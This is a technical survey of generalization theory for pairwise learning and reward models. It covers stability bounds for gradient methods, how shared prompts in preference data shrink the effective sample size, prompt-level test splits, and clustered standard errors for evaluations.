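In *Stability and Optimization Error of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Pairwise Learning*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2019) derived the same limit for a learner that compares each newly drawn item with all earlier draws. The replaced item is the new one with probability 1/n, and then it affects the whole step. Otherwise, it makes up on average 1/n of the earlier draws and affects only that share of the step. Each case adds 2ηG/n to the expected distance, regardless of the number of comparisons per step.

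If the loss is strongly convex, for example because it includes a penalty, every step on shared data also pulls the two models closer together. Shen and colleagues show that β then never exceeds 8G²/(μn), however long training runs, where μ measures the strength of the convexity.

### Comparing each item only with the one before

Yang, Lei and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Stochastic and Online Gradient Descent Algorithms for Pairwise Learning*, studied the least computationally demanding version, which uses a buffer of size 1 and pairs each item with the one immediately before it. Kar and colleagues had left open whether a constant buffer size can be enough. The 2021 analysis shows that it can for convex losses, with an excess risk of order 1/√n.

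The difficulty was that the current model has already learned from the previous item, which is also in the new pair. Yang and colleagues instead use the model from one step earlier, which is independent of both items. A single step of size η changes the loss by at most G²η, so this substitution adds an error of order η, which is no larger than an error that gradient descent makes anyway. The argument does not apply to the two-model learner, for which a buffer of one item failed, because that learner jumps between distant models.

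If the items arrive in a stream and the learner sees each of them once, there is no training set to overfit. With D for the distance from the starting point to the best model, the expected excess risk of the averaged model is at most

D²/(2nη) + 3G²η/2,

and the best step size makes this √3·GD/√n. For the logistic loss with feature vectors of length at most 1, G is 2. With D = 5 and a million items, the bound is 0.017. If the learner keeps its parameters within distance 5 of the starting point, a version of the theorem that holds with 95% probability gives about 0.07. These figures are far more useful than those from uniform stability, although the learner makes only one comparison per item.

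For a buffer of the s most recent items, the same argument gives an optimization error of order √(s/T) after T steps. The error grows with s because the proof has to go back s steps, which does not mean that larger buffers do harm. In the experiments, a buffer of one item did about as well as much larger ones. On a data set of diabetes patients, five methods, including one with a buffer of 200 items and one with 100 for each class, had an average AUC between 0.825 and 0.831. The two methods with large buffers took longer to converge.

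### When to stop training

With a fixed data set, the learner can go through the items many times. The expected excess risk is then at most

8G²Tη/n + D²/(2Tη) + 3G²η/2.

The first term bounds the generalization gap, which can grow with every step. The other two bound the optimization error, which is how far the training loss is from its minimum. The table again uses a million items and η = 0.001.

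| Steps T | Steps per item | Limit on the gap | Limit on the optimization error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.003 | 0.131 | 0.13 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.05 |
| 10,000,000 | 10 | 0.320 | 0.007 | 0.33 |

Stopping early has the same effect as a penalty. If T is proportional to n and η to 1/√T, the sum is of order 1/√n. Lei and colleagues prove a high-probability version for random pairs, again with an extra factor of log n. The older √n·β bound would give only a constant here.

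Shen and colleagues use the trade-off between stability and optimization error to limit how fast training can converge. For smooth convex losses on a bounded set of parameters, every method has an excess risk of at least order 1/√n for some distribution, so an algorithm that is very stable after T steps must still have a large optimization error. They conclude that with step sizes proportional to 1/√t, the worst-case optimization error of the averaged model can't fall faster than 1/√T, which matches the known upper bound up to a logarithmic factor.

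The hinge loss is convex but not smooth. Near its kink, two almost identical models can have quite different gradients, so even a step on the same pair can move them apart. Convexity limits the growth of their squared distance to 4G²η² per step, which adds a term of order G²η√T to β. To reach the rate 1/√n, Yang and colleagues need about n² steps with η of order T^(−3/4), compared with about n steps for a smooth loss. They also describe a more elaborate algorithm that needs only about n steps.

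### Losses that are not convex

Without convexity, a step on the same pair can multiply the distance between two models by up to 1 + ηH. Shen and colleagues' recursion for the distance then implies, for a constant step size,

β ≤ 4G²(exp(HηT) − 1)/(Hn).

This bound is useful only when HηT is small. With H = 1, η = 0.001 and a million steps, the exponential is e^1000.

Shen and colleagues avoid the explosion with quickly shrinking steps of size c/t. For a loss between 0 and 1, β is then of order T^(Hc/(1+Hc))/n. With c = H = 1, G = 2 and a million items and steps, their bound is 0.008. With H = 100 it is 0.9, which is too large to be useful for a loss that is at most 1. A smaller c restores stability but slows training further. The first million steps add up to only about 14c, compared with 1,000 for a constant η of 0.001.

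The Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition is a weaker substitute for convexity. It requires the squared norm of the risk's gradient to be at least 2μ times the gap between the risk and its minimum value, so the risk has no poor local minima where training could get stuck. Under this condition, Yang and colleagues obtain an excess risk of order n^(−(2H+μ)/(4H+μ)), up to a factor that depends on μ and grows roughly as 1/μ when μ is small. The exponent lies between −⅗ and −½ because μ cannot exceed H.

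*Learning Rates for Nonconvex Pairwise Learning* bounds the difference between the gradients of the population risk and the empirical risk for all models at once. For models with d parameters, the difference is at most of order √(d/n), so a model with a nearly zero training gradient also has a small population gradient. The paper credits Lei, Liu and Ying (2021) with the first such result for pairs, and with a rate of n^(−2/3) under the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition. It improves this rate to 1/n, and to 1/n² if the best model's loss is close to zero. Under this condition, the excess risk is at most the squared norm of the population gradient divided by 2μ, so a gradient of order 1/n gives an excess risk of order 1/n². But the theorem requires n to exceed a constant times (γ/μ)²d, where γ limits how fast the gradients vary between models.

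### Updating one parameter at a time

Randomized coordinate descent picks one parameter at random in each step and adjusts it using the loss over all pairs. Wu, Hu and Lei (2025), in *Stability-based Generalization Analysis of Randomized Coordinate Descent for Pairwise Learning*, bound its excess risk for smooth losses when the empirical risk is convex. The rate is 1/√n after about d√n steps and, in the low-noise case, 1/n after about dn steps. With strong convexity, the rate is √(log n)/n after about d log n steps.

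Wu and colleagues compare these numbers with the n steps that stochastic gradient descent needs for the same 1/√n rate, as Lei, Liu and Ying had shown. But unless the loss has a special structure, as the squared loss does, each coordinate step sums over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, while each stochastic gradient step computes a full gradient on a single pair. For 10,000 items, d√n coordinate steps therefore require about 500,000 times as much computation as 10,000 stochastic gradient steps.

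In return, coordinate descent is more stable than stochastic gradient descent. The replaced item has a small influence on every coordinate step, whereas in stochastic gradient descent it has no influence on most steps and a large influence on a few. Wu and colleagues tested this by training linear models for AUC on two data sets that differed in one item and tracking the distance between the models' parameters. They repeated the experiment 100 times and report that the results agree with their bounds, which favor coordinate descent. They also report a much smaller distance for the logistic loss than for the hinge loss, which their theorems don't cover because it is not smooth. The experiments did not measure test error.

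### Choosing pairs during training

The stability results for gradient descent assume that the learner draws pairs with fixed, equal probabilities. Many practical methods instead favor pairs with a high loss or a large gradient, and adjust their choice as training proceeds. Zhou, Lei and Kabán's 2025 paper on adaptive sampling combines stability with a PAC-Bayes bound to cover such methods. As the prior P, Zhou and colleagues take the uniform distribution over all sequences of T pairs, and as Q the distribution that the learner actually uses. For a smooth convex loss between 0 and M, the expected gap is at most a constant times

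(KL(Q, P) + ln(1/δ)) · max{G²η(T/n + 1 + √(T/n)) ln² n, M/√n}.

If the algorithm is stable under uniform sampling, the bound holds for every sampling distribution Q, even one that the learner derives from the training data. A similar result covers adversarial training, in which an opponent tries to raise the loss during training. The paper contains no experiments.

The divergence severely restricts sampling because it adds up over the steps. Suppose the learner draws half of the pairs three times as often as the other half. Each step then adds 0.13 to the divergence, and a million steps add about 131,000. With a million items, M/√n is M/1,000, so the bound is at least 131M, ignoring the constant. The bound falls below M only if the total divergence stays under 1,000, which allows the favored pairs to be only about 9% more likely than the others. When T is proportional to n, the bound therefore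 tends to zero only if sampling approaches uniform as the data set grows.

### Fine-tuning a whole network

A developer can train a reward model by freezing a pretrained language model and fitting only a linear final layer. The score is then a linear function of fixed features, so the Bradley–Terry loss is convex and smooth in the trained weights. G and H depend only on the norms of the feature vectors. If the items are independent, the results on convex losses apply directly, including the small in-expectation bounds.

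Fine-tuning the whole network also changes the features, and the loss is no longer convex in the parameters. Because successive layers multiply each other's weights, G and H are finite only if training keeps the weights in a bounded region, and even there H may be very large. The bound with exp(HηT) is then useful only for extremely short training, and steps of size c/t would have to start from a tiny c. Known cases of the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition include networks with one hidden layer and deep networks without nonlinearities, under suitable assumptions on the data, but these are far simpler than a language model. Developers also usually train with Adam, which rescales each parameter's steps according to its past gradients, while the theorems here cover only plain gradient steps.

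The gradient-comparison bounds do not require small step sizes, but they depend on the number of parameters, d. For a network with seven billion parameters and n = one million items, √(d/n) is about 84.

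## Reward-model data with shared prompts and responses, since 2022

The bounds for training a linear final layer assume independent items, but the items in most preference data are not independent because several responses answer the same prompt. Often one annotator also ranks all K responses to a prompt, which produces all K(K − 1)/2 comparisons at once.

### Up to 36 comparisons from one ranking

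*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) described such data for InstructGPT, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Labelers ranked four to nine responses to each prompt, which gives 6 to 36 comparisons per prompt, or roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million across the 33,000 training prompts.

"Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback" (2022) reports that the reward model tended to overfit after a single pass over the data when all the comparisons were shuffled into one data set. The paper attributes this to repetition. When K responses to a prompt are ranked, each appears in K − 1 comparisons, so one pass over the data can update the model K − 1 times on the same text. The paper's solution was to put all comparisons from a prompt into the same batch and average their losses, so that the model processes each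 response only once per pass over the data. A batch contained 64 prompts and up to 2,304 comparisons. Validation accuracy and log loss improved considerably. Training also took less computation, because a ranking of nine responses needs nine forward passes through the network, while 36 separate comparisons need 72.

The theory so far does not explain this result. If every prompt has the same K, shuffled and grouped training minimize the same empirical risk, so any bound that covers a whole class of models is the same for both. For a convex loss, the stability argument for gradient descent also gives both the same bound if the step size and the number of comparisons per batch are equal. In shuffled training, the 36 comparisons from one prompt are spread over many batches, and each comparison has a weight of 1/2,304. In grouped training, all 36 are in one batch, but their total weight is still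 1/64. Changing the prompt can therefore move the learned parameters equally far in both cases.

The cause is probably how large networks learn. A network may memorize a response from the first comparison that includes it, then use those details to get later comparisons of that response right. The online learner that memorized the relevance of documents had a misleadingly low loss for the same reason.

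### How recent preference data are built

Full rankings of up to nine responses are one of several formats. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes InstructGPT's grouping by prompt as typical for such rankings. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends four to eight responses per prompt, three annotators per pair and only one pass over the data.

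Other training reports treat each comparison as a separate example. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) defines an example as a prompt with a preferred and a rejected response, and applies the Bradley–Terry loss to each one. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) used the same loss on 26 million pairs selected from 40 million in more than 40 public sources.

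Public data sets differ widely in how many comparisons share a prompt. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (2026) uses two. In its version of Chatbot Arena, where users compare two chatbots' answers to their own question, every prompt has one comparison. In MT-Bench, people compared six models' answers to the same small set of questions. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (2026) presents a data set in which 95.8% of prompts have exactly one accepted response, usually written by an expert, and most have two or three rejected ones.

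| Data | Prompts | Comparisons | Typical prompt block |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT reward model | 33,000 | 0.2 to 1.2 million | Ranking of 4 to 9 responses |
| Chatbot Arena | 32,980 | 32,980 | One pair |
| MT-Bench | 160 | 2,396 | Nearly all 15 pairs of six responses |
| *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* | 2,243 | 5,386 | One accepted response, each rejected one compared with it |

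Some developers also use a model to select comparisons. Liu and colleagues looked for up to eight new pairs similar to each one their current reward model got wrong. *RightDiff* (2026) trains a reward model that writes out its judgments. For reinforcement learning, it uses only comparisons that an earlier version of the model judged correctly in two to six of eight attempts. Whether a comparison enters the training set then depends on other prompts and their labels, so even different prompts are no longer independent. The calculations below assume no such selection.

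### Prompt blocks as independent examples

The following results are derived from the earlier theory. The m prompt blocks are independent if the prompts and the annotators who judge them are drawn independently. If a model's loss on a block is defined as its average loss over the block's comparisons, the blocks become m ordinary training examples. One can swap a whole block with its ghost, so the standard Rademacher bound holds with m in place of N. Averaging within blocks cannot raise the complexity above that of m independent comparisons, by the convexity argument Hoeffding used for orderings.

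The dependency graph gives the same effective sample size. All comparisons within a block depend on the same prompt, so each set in a cover can contain only one comparison per block. Hence χ = K(K − 1)/2 and N/χ = m. The effective sample size does not increase with K because the bound must hold even for losses that depend only on the prompt. If a model gets either all or none of a prompt's comparisons right, one comparison per prompt is as informative as 36.

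Stability also carries over. Take a linear head on a frozen language model, with weights w that minimize the average loss plus a penalty (λ/2)‖w‖². The loss on each comparison is convex and changes by at most L per unit of distance between two weight vectors. Let w and w′ be the minimizers before and after one prompt block changes. The two objectives differ only in the terms for that block, which has a weight of 1/m. Because of the penalty, each objective is higher at the other's minimizer by at least (λ/2)‖w − w′‖². Adding the two inequalities, much as in the proof for regularized ranking, gives

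λ‖w − w′‖² ≤ (2L/m)‖w − w′‖,

so the weights move by at most 2L/(λm). A single response takes part in K − 1 of its block's K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, a share of 2/K. Replacing it therefore moves the weights by at most 4L/(λmK).

For the logistic loss with feature vectors of length at most 1, L is 2. With 10,000 prompts, nine responses each and λ = 0.1, changing one prompt moves the weights by at most 0.004 and changes the loss on any comparison by at most 0.008. Changing one response moves the weights by at most 0.0009 and changes the loss by at most 0.0018.

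The expected gap between training loss and loss on a new prompt is at most 0.008, because a new prompt comes with a whole new block. If the model is used only to judge new responses to its training prompts, two responses change instead of a whole block, and the expected gap is at most 0.0036. This second bound assumes that the responses to a given prompt, and the labels of their comparisons, are independent of each other.

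### How much the extra comparisons are worth

The effective sample size m from the bound is a worst case. The variance of the average loss shows how much the additional comparisons help in a typical case. For a fixed model, let μ(x) be the expected loss on two random responses to the prompt x. Conditional on the prompt, Hoeffding's formula applies to the K responses. The variance of the average over all N comparisons is therefore

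(1/m) · [Var μ(x) + (2/(K(K − 1))) · (2(K − 2)ζ₁ + ζ₂)].

Here ζ₁ and ζ₂ are the earlier variances, now computed within each prompt and averaged over prompts. Var μ measures how much the difficulty of comparing responses varies across prompts. More responses reduce the second term but do not change Var μ.

Suppose that Var μ = 0.02, ζ₁ = 0.03 and ζ₂ = 0.18. The loss on a single comparison has variance 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20. Two comparisons that share a response then have a correlation of 0.25, and two that share only the prompt have a correlation of 0.10. With nine responses, the block average has variance

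0.02 + (14 · 0.03 + 0.18)/36 ≈ 0.0367.

A thousand such prompts give 36,000 comparisons, but their average has the same variance as the average of about 5,450 independent ones. Using one comparison from each of 36,000 prompts would reduce the variance by a factor of almost seven, but it would require 72,000 responses instead of 9,000. Spreading 9,000 responses over 4,500 prompts, with two each, would give only 4,500 comparisons. The table shows other ways to divide the 9,000 responses.

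| Responses per prompt K | Prompts | Comparisons | Effective sample size (by variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,500 | 4,500 | 4,500 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 9,000 | 6,000 |
| 4 | 2,250 | 13,500 | 6,429 |
| 5 | 1,800 | 18,000 | 6,429 |
| 6 | 1,500 | 22,500 | 6,250 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 36,000 | 5,455 |

Four or five responses per prompt work best here. In general, for a fixed number n of responses, the variance is

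(1/n) · [K · Var μ + 4ζ₁ + 2(ζ₂ − 2ζ₁)/(K − 1)].

The first term grows with K and the last one shrinks. Their sum is smallest near K = 1 + √(2(ζ₂ − 2ζ₁)/Var μ), which is 4.5 in the example. If Var μ is larger than ζ₂ − 2ζ₁, two responses per prompt are best.

For an average over single responses, with the total number of responses fixed, *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) gives a variance proportional to K · V_between + V_within, where K is the number of responses per prompt and V_between and V_within are the variances between and within prompts. One response per prompt is therefore always best. With pairs, a third response per prompt raises the number of comparisons from one to three, which can outweigh the loss of some prompts.

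The best K also depends on costs. In the example, it rises to eight if obtaining a new prompt costs as much as five responses. In reinforcement learning, where a language model generates responses for a reward model to score, *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) finds that the best number of responses per prompt also grows with the relative cost of processing a new prompt, though less than proportionally.

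### Rankings and shared annotators

The formula assumes that label noise is independent across comparisons. This is plausible if a different person judges each pair. If one person ranks all nine responses, misreading the prompt can affect all 36 comparisons, and misjudging one response can affect eight of them. Part of ζ₂ then moves to Var μ and ζ₁, where averaging reduces it less or not at all. If 0.02 of the 0.18 moves to Var μ, the 36,000 comparisons are worth about 3,560 independent ones, fewer than the 4,500 from two responses per prompt.

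Rating responses separately has a similar effect. In the HelpSteer data, people rated each response on its own. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) uses 7,497 prompts from this data, each with four responses. If a developer forms pairs by comparing the ratings of the four responses to a prompt, one mistaken rating affects all three comparisons that include that response.

If every comparison includes the same accepted response, the block average has variance Var μ + ζ₁ + (ζ₂ − ζ₁)/J for J rejected responses. With the example's values, a prompt is equivalent to 1.6 independent comparisons for J = 2 and 2.0 for J = 3. Adding rejected responses cannot raise this number above 4, whereas it approaches 10 if all pairs of responses are compared and the number of responses grows.

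Annotators usually label many prompts, which makes different blocks dependent. Suppose 40 annotators label equally many prompts each, and the model's error rate varies between annotators with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points, or a variance of 0.001. If this variance is part of the 0.02 in Var μ, the variance of the overall average becomes

0.0357/m + 0.001/40.

For 1,000 prompts with nine responses each, the effective sample size falls from 5,450 to about 3,300. For 10,000 prompts, it falls from 54,500 to about 7,000, and adding more prompts cannot raise it above 8,000. This limit applies when the goal is to predict the preferences of annotators in general, but the second term disappears if only the preferences of these 40 people matter.

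### Blocks of different sizes

In *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data*, the number of rejected responses varies from one to five, and InstructGPT's labelers ranked between four and nine responses. If every comparison has the same weight, a prompt with nine responses counts six times as much as one with four. Suppose half of 1,000 prompts have four responses and half have nine. Hoeffding's inequality for block averages depends on the sum of the squared block weights and gives an effective sample size of 662. N/χ is even lower, at 583. Giving each prompt the same weight raises the effective sample size to 1,000.

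The variance changes less. In the example, the effective sample size is about 3,530 with equal weights for comparisons and 3,750 with equal weights for prompts. Weighting also changes the training objective if K depends on the prompt. If difficult questions attract more answers, equal weights for comparisons give those questions more total weight. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) uses answers from StackExchange, where the number of answers varies by question, and gives every prompt the same total weight.

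*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory of these models does not require both responses to answer the same prompt. It argues that comparisons across prompts improve label quality, because the responses differ more in quality on average. But these comparisons also link prompt blocks, so m is no longer necessarily the number of independent examples. If each prompt has only one response, the items are independent again, and the earlier theory of U-statistics and comparison graphs applies.

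### Overlap and the precision of the weights

All these effective sample sizes describe the average loss of a fixed model. The precision of a linear head's learned weights depends instead on the average gradient of the loss at the best weights, and overlap can affect that average less. Suppose that the Bradley–Terry model with a linear score is exactly right (a common assumption in published sample-complexity theorems for reward models) and that each comparison's label is independent of the others. Given two responses, the gradient then averages to zero over the random label, so the gradients of two comparisons are uncorrelated even if they share a response. In large samples, the 36 comparisons of nine responses determine the weights about as precisely as 36 comparisons from different prompts.

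A single annotator's ranking removes most of this advantage. Take K equally good responses that an annotator puts in random order, and let φᵢ be the feature vector of response i. At the correct weights, the gradient of the block's total loss is −Σ Sᵢφᵢ, where Sᵢ is the number of responses ranked below i minus (K − 1)/2. In a random ranking, Sᵢ has variance (K² − 1)/12. With independent labels it would be only (K − 1)/4. All covariances grow by the same factor, (K + 1)/3, so the ranking is worth

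3K(K − 1)/(2(K + 1))

independent comparisons. That is 3.6 for four responses and 10.8 for nine, instead of 6 and 36. For large K it approaches 1.5K, so the information in a ranking grows with the number of responses rather than the number of pairs. Still, a ranking of nine is worth 1.2 comparisons per response, while separate pairs are worth 0.5.

These numbers are higher than those for the average loss because the calculation ignores error in the model itself. If a linear score cannot represent people's preferences, the gradients within a prompt are correlated even when the labels are independent, and adding prompts helps more.

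### Experiments with more prompts or more responses

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, compared using more prompts with using more responses per prompt. They divided 48,000 responses among 24,000, 16,000 or 12,000 prompts, giving two, three or four responses per prompt. A smaller version used 6,000 responses in total. The prompts came from a public data set on helpfulness and harmlessness that has two responses for each prompt. Curie and Alpaca, two language models, provided the third and fourth. One reward model ranked all the responses, and another scored the fine-tuned models' output. Some of these models learned from the full ranking, and others only from the top response. The table gives the average scores for 48,000 responses.

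| Model and training signal | 24,000 prompts, K = 2 | 16,000 prompts, K = 3 | 12,000 prompts, K = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B, full ranking | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, top response | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, full ranking | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, top response | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

Four responses per prompt also beat two in all four rows of the smaller version. For OPT-1.3B with the full ranking, doubling the prompts from 12,000 to 24,000 at two responses each (K = 2) added 1.0 point, while keeping 12,000 prompts and doubling the responses to four each added 2.5 points.

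The direction of this result agrees with the variance calculation, in which moving from two to four responses increased the effective sample size by 43%. But the experiment does not test that calculation. The additional responses came from different models, so a larger K also brought more varied text. Models trained only on the top response, without comparisons, gained about as much as the others, probably because the best of four responses is better than the best of two. The study also didn't measure the accuracy of a trained reward model.

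In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained reward models on only one comparison from each set of K candidate responses, between the best response and either the worst or a random other one. This avoids the overlap that can arise when one set yields several pairs. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated the responses, Skywork-Reward-V2 labeled them, and the reward model was a linear head on a frozen network. With 2,048 pairs and K = 16, the reward model was as accurate as with 8,192 pairs and K = 2.

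The first option needs a quarter as many training pairs but twice as many responses, 32,768 instead of 16,384. It also needs more comparisons if people judge two responses at a time. Finding the best of 16 takes 15 comparisons, so the 2,048 pairs would need 30,720, against 8,192 for K = 2. Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large K when labels are scarce because they count at most log₂ K comparisons (rounded up) to pick the best of K in a tournament, but that is the number of rounds. Their advice holds only if a person can pick the best of many responses almost as easily as the better of two, which they suggest may be true of images.

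They attribute the benefit of a large K to the clearer difference in quality between the two responses in a pair. The drawback is that pairs rarely contain two responses of middling quality. On synthetic data with 131,072 pairs, K = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than K = 8. With real prompts, a smaller K became as accurate as a larger one as the number of pairs grew, but not more accurate.

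*Test-Time Optimization of Query Embeddings with Ranking Aware Reward Maximization* (2026) reports a similar dependence on the budget in a document search experiment that varied how many documents received a relevance score for each query. Scoring more documents for fewer queries worked better when the budget averaged two scores per query, but covering more queries worked better when it averaged ten.

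The choice between more prompts and more responses per prompt also arises for test data. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) simulated noisy annotators who sorted the responses to each prompt, keeping the total number of comparisons fixed. It checked how well a reward model's test accuracy predicted the performance of language models that used the reward model. More responses per prompt improved the prediction when the reward model picked the best of several responses, though the benefit soon leveled off. They made little difference when the reward model guided reinforcement learning.

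### Splitting test data by prompt

A test set can measure performance on new prompts only if its prompts do not appear in the training data. Holding out random comparisons does not ensure this. Suppose one annotator ranks nine responses to a prompt and a developer randomly holds out 10% of the comparisons. If the training data show that response 1 beats response 2 and response 2 beats response 3, then response 1 must beat response 3 in the held-out comparison. About 73% of the held-out labels follow from the training labels in this way. A model that memorized the training prompts could therefore do well on the test without learning anything about other prompts.

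Assigning prompts to the training and test sets before forming any pairs keeps all pairs from the same prompt in the same set. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* does this, and *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) similarly reserves 1,000 prompts for testing. Ouyang and colleagues went further and split InstructGPT's data by user, because one customer may submit many similar prompts.

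Prompts can still be duplicated across data splits when data come from several sources. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) checked a final test set of 24,806 comparisons against its training, validation and earlier test data. After standardizing the prompts' text, it found that 2,245 comparisons, or 9%, shared a prompt with one of these sets, though only 121 shared one with the training data. Removing all 2,245 left 22,561 comparisons on 12,554 prompts.

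### Error bars for comparisons that share prompts

Even with a clean split, the test comparisons within a prompt remain dependent. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors for such data. Let ℓ_pk be the loss on the k-th comparison of prompt p, and R̂ the average over all N test comparisons. Then

SE² = (1/N²) · Σ_p [Σ_k (ℓ_pk − R̂)]².

The formula sums the deviations within each prompt before squaring. If the deviations mostly have the same sign, the sum is large and the standard error grows. If they are unrelated, the products of different deviations cancel on average, and the result is the ordinary standard error. The formula needs no estimate of ζ₁ or Var μ and works for any pattern of comparisons within a prompt.

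With the values from the example, accuracy on a test set of 1,000 prompts and 36,000 comparisons has a standard error of 0.0061, while the usual formula for independent comparisons gives 0.0024. An accuracy of 72% therefore has a 95% margin of error of 1.2 percentage points instead of 0.5. The design effect, a correction from survey statistics that *GYROval* (2026) quotes, gives the same result. It multiplies the variance by 1 + ρ(n̄ − 1), where n̄ is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is their average correlation. Here n̄ is 36 and ρ is 0.16, so the variance is 6.6 times as large as it would be for independent comparisons.

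Miller measured the effect on language-model tests that contain related questions. On reading-comprehension tests, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one for DROP but only 1.10 times for RACE-H. MGSM has the same mathematics problems in ten languages. Its ratio was 1.88, which implies a correlation of about 0.28 between versions of a problem. These tests contain no preference data, but the results show that the correction can be small or large.

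Miller recommends comparing two reward models by computing the clustered standard error from the difference between their losses on each comparison. The effect of prompts that are difficult for both models then largely cancels out. In the example, if the models' average losses on a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the margin for the difference in accuracy is 1.2 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for two separate test sets of the same size. A wrong label also tends to count against both models, which raises the correlation further.

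The bootstrap instead estimates the error by repeatedly resampling the test data. It must draw whole prompts with all their comparisons, as the software library *evalci* (2026) does with clusters.

Both methods need a reasonably large number of clusters. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 and notes that with 11 to 20 clusters, a test with a nominal 5% error rate gives false positives 8% to 12% of the time. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against intervals based on the normal distribution, including clustered ones, for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. MT-Bench's 2,396 comparisons come from 160 prompts, which are the first and second turns of only 80 conversations.

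Clustering by prompt does not account for annotators who label many prompts. In the example with 40 annotators and 1,000 prompts, the standard error for annotators in general is 0.0078 instead of 0.0061. *ResponseRank* (2025) uses the MultiPref data set, in which 227 people judged responses to 5,323 prompts, with four judgments for each comparison. Such data can be clustered by annotator as well as by prompt.

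Splitting the data by annotator directly tests whether a reward model can predict the preferences of people who did not label its training data. Ouyang and colleagues divided their labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models predicted the preferences of labelers in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of labelers in the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy.

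## Guarantees for reward models and what they assume, 2023–2026

Published guarantees for reward models are of two kinds. The first bounds the error in scores estimated from people's choices, treating the prompts and responses as fixed and only the labels as random. The second bounds the error on responses to new prompts, which also depends on which prompts were sampled. A comparison that shares its prompt with 35 others can count in full toward the first bound but do little to tighten the second.

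### Fixed prompts and new prompts

A linear reward model shows the difference. It gives response a to prompt x the score ⟨w, φ(x, a)⟩, where φ(x, a) is a known vector of d features, such as the output of a frozen language model, and w is a vector of weights. For the k-th comparison, let uₖ be the feature vector of the first response minus that of the second, and let sₖ be +1 if the person preferred the first and −1 otherwise. The Bradley–Terry loss, which is the negative log-likelihood divided by N, is

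(1/N) · Σ log(1 + exp(−sₖ⟨w, uₖ⟩)).

Let ŵ minimize this loss over all weight vectors of norm at most B, and suppose that the model is exactly right for some w₀ in this set. The feature differences form a matrix

A = (1/N) · Σ uₖuₖᵀ,

which defines a norm by ‖v‖²_A = vᵀAv. For v = ŵ − w₀, this is the average of ⟨v, uₖ⟩², or the mean squared error of the predicted score differences on the training comparisons.

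To bound it, hold all prompts and responses fixed. The gradient of the loss at w₀ is an average of the vectors uₖ, each multiplied by the deviation of its label from the expected value. These deviations have mean zero and variance at most ¼. If the labels are independent, so are the deviations, however often the same prompt or response occurs. The expected squared length of the gradient, measured with the inverse of A, is therefore at most d/(4N). The loss also curves upwards at a rate of at least γ in the A-norm, where γ = 1/(2 + e^M + e^(−M)) and M is the largest possible score difference. Together these facts give

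E‖ŵ − w₀‖²_A ≤ d/(4γ²N).

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, prove a version that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. For any λ > 0, the error in the norm of A + λI is at most

C · √((d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²N) + λB²).

The added λI covers directions in which the training comparisons do not vary. (Their γ uses M = LB, where L is the largest length of a feature vector. The difference of two such vectors can be 2L long, so M should be 2LB, as it is in their theorem on split rankings.)

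For 1,000 prompts with nine responses each, d = 100, and feature and weight vectors of length at most 1, the bound on the mean squared error is 0.063 if all 36,000 comparisons have independent labels and 2.3 if each prompt has only one comparison. The curvature γ matters even more than the sample size. If score differences can reach 10 instead of 2, 1/γ² rises from 91 to 485,000,000, and no realistic data set makes the bound informative.

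For new prompts, the relevant matrix is Ā, the expectation of uuᵀ for a fresh prompt and two random responses to it. The 36 comparisons of nine responses span at most eight directions, because every difference is a combination of the differences from one of the responses. With K responses per prompt, data from m prompts can therefore determine all d weights only if m(K − 1) is at least d. Rare features can require more prompts. If a feature matters only for legal questions, which make up 2% of prompts, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 50 prompts contains no legal questions, and its 1,800 comparisons then contain no information about the feature's weight.

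A standard inequality for sums of random matrices gives a sufficient number of prompts. Suppose no prompt's average of uuᵀ exceeds R times Ā in any direction. Once m reaches about 6.5R ln(d/δ), with probability at least 1 − δ, A is at least half of Ā in every direction and the mean squared error on new prompts is at most d/(2γ²N). In the example, R has to be at least 12.5, and about 1,000 prompts suffice for R = 20 and δ = 5%. The mean squared error on new prompts is then at most 0.126. The excess risk over the best possible model is at most an eighth of this bound, because the second derivative of the logistic loss never exceeds ¼.

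In this model, once the number of prompts passes a threshold, the error falls as the number of comparisons grows. This holds only if the linear score is exactly right. Otherwise, part of the error in the weights shrinks only as 1/m, however many responses each prompt has.

### How the comparisons connect the items

The oldest setting of this kind has no features. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives each of n items its own score and fixes in advance which pairs people compare. The vector uₖ has a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere, and A is the Laplacian matrix of the comparison graph. The scores must lie within a fixed range, and they must sum to zero because only their differences affect the labels.

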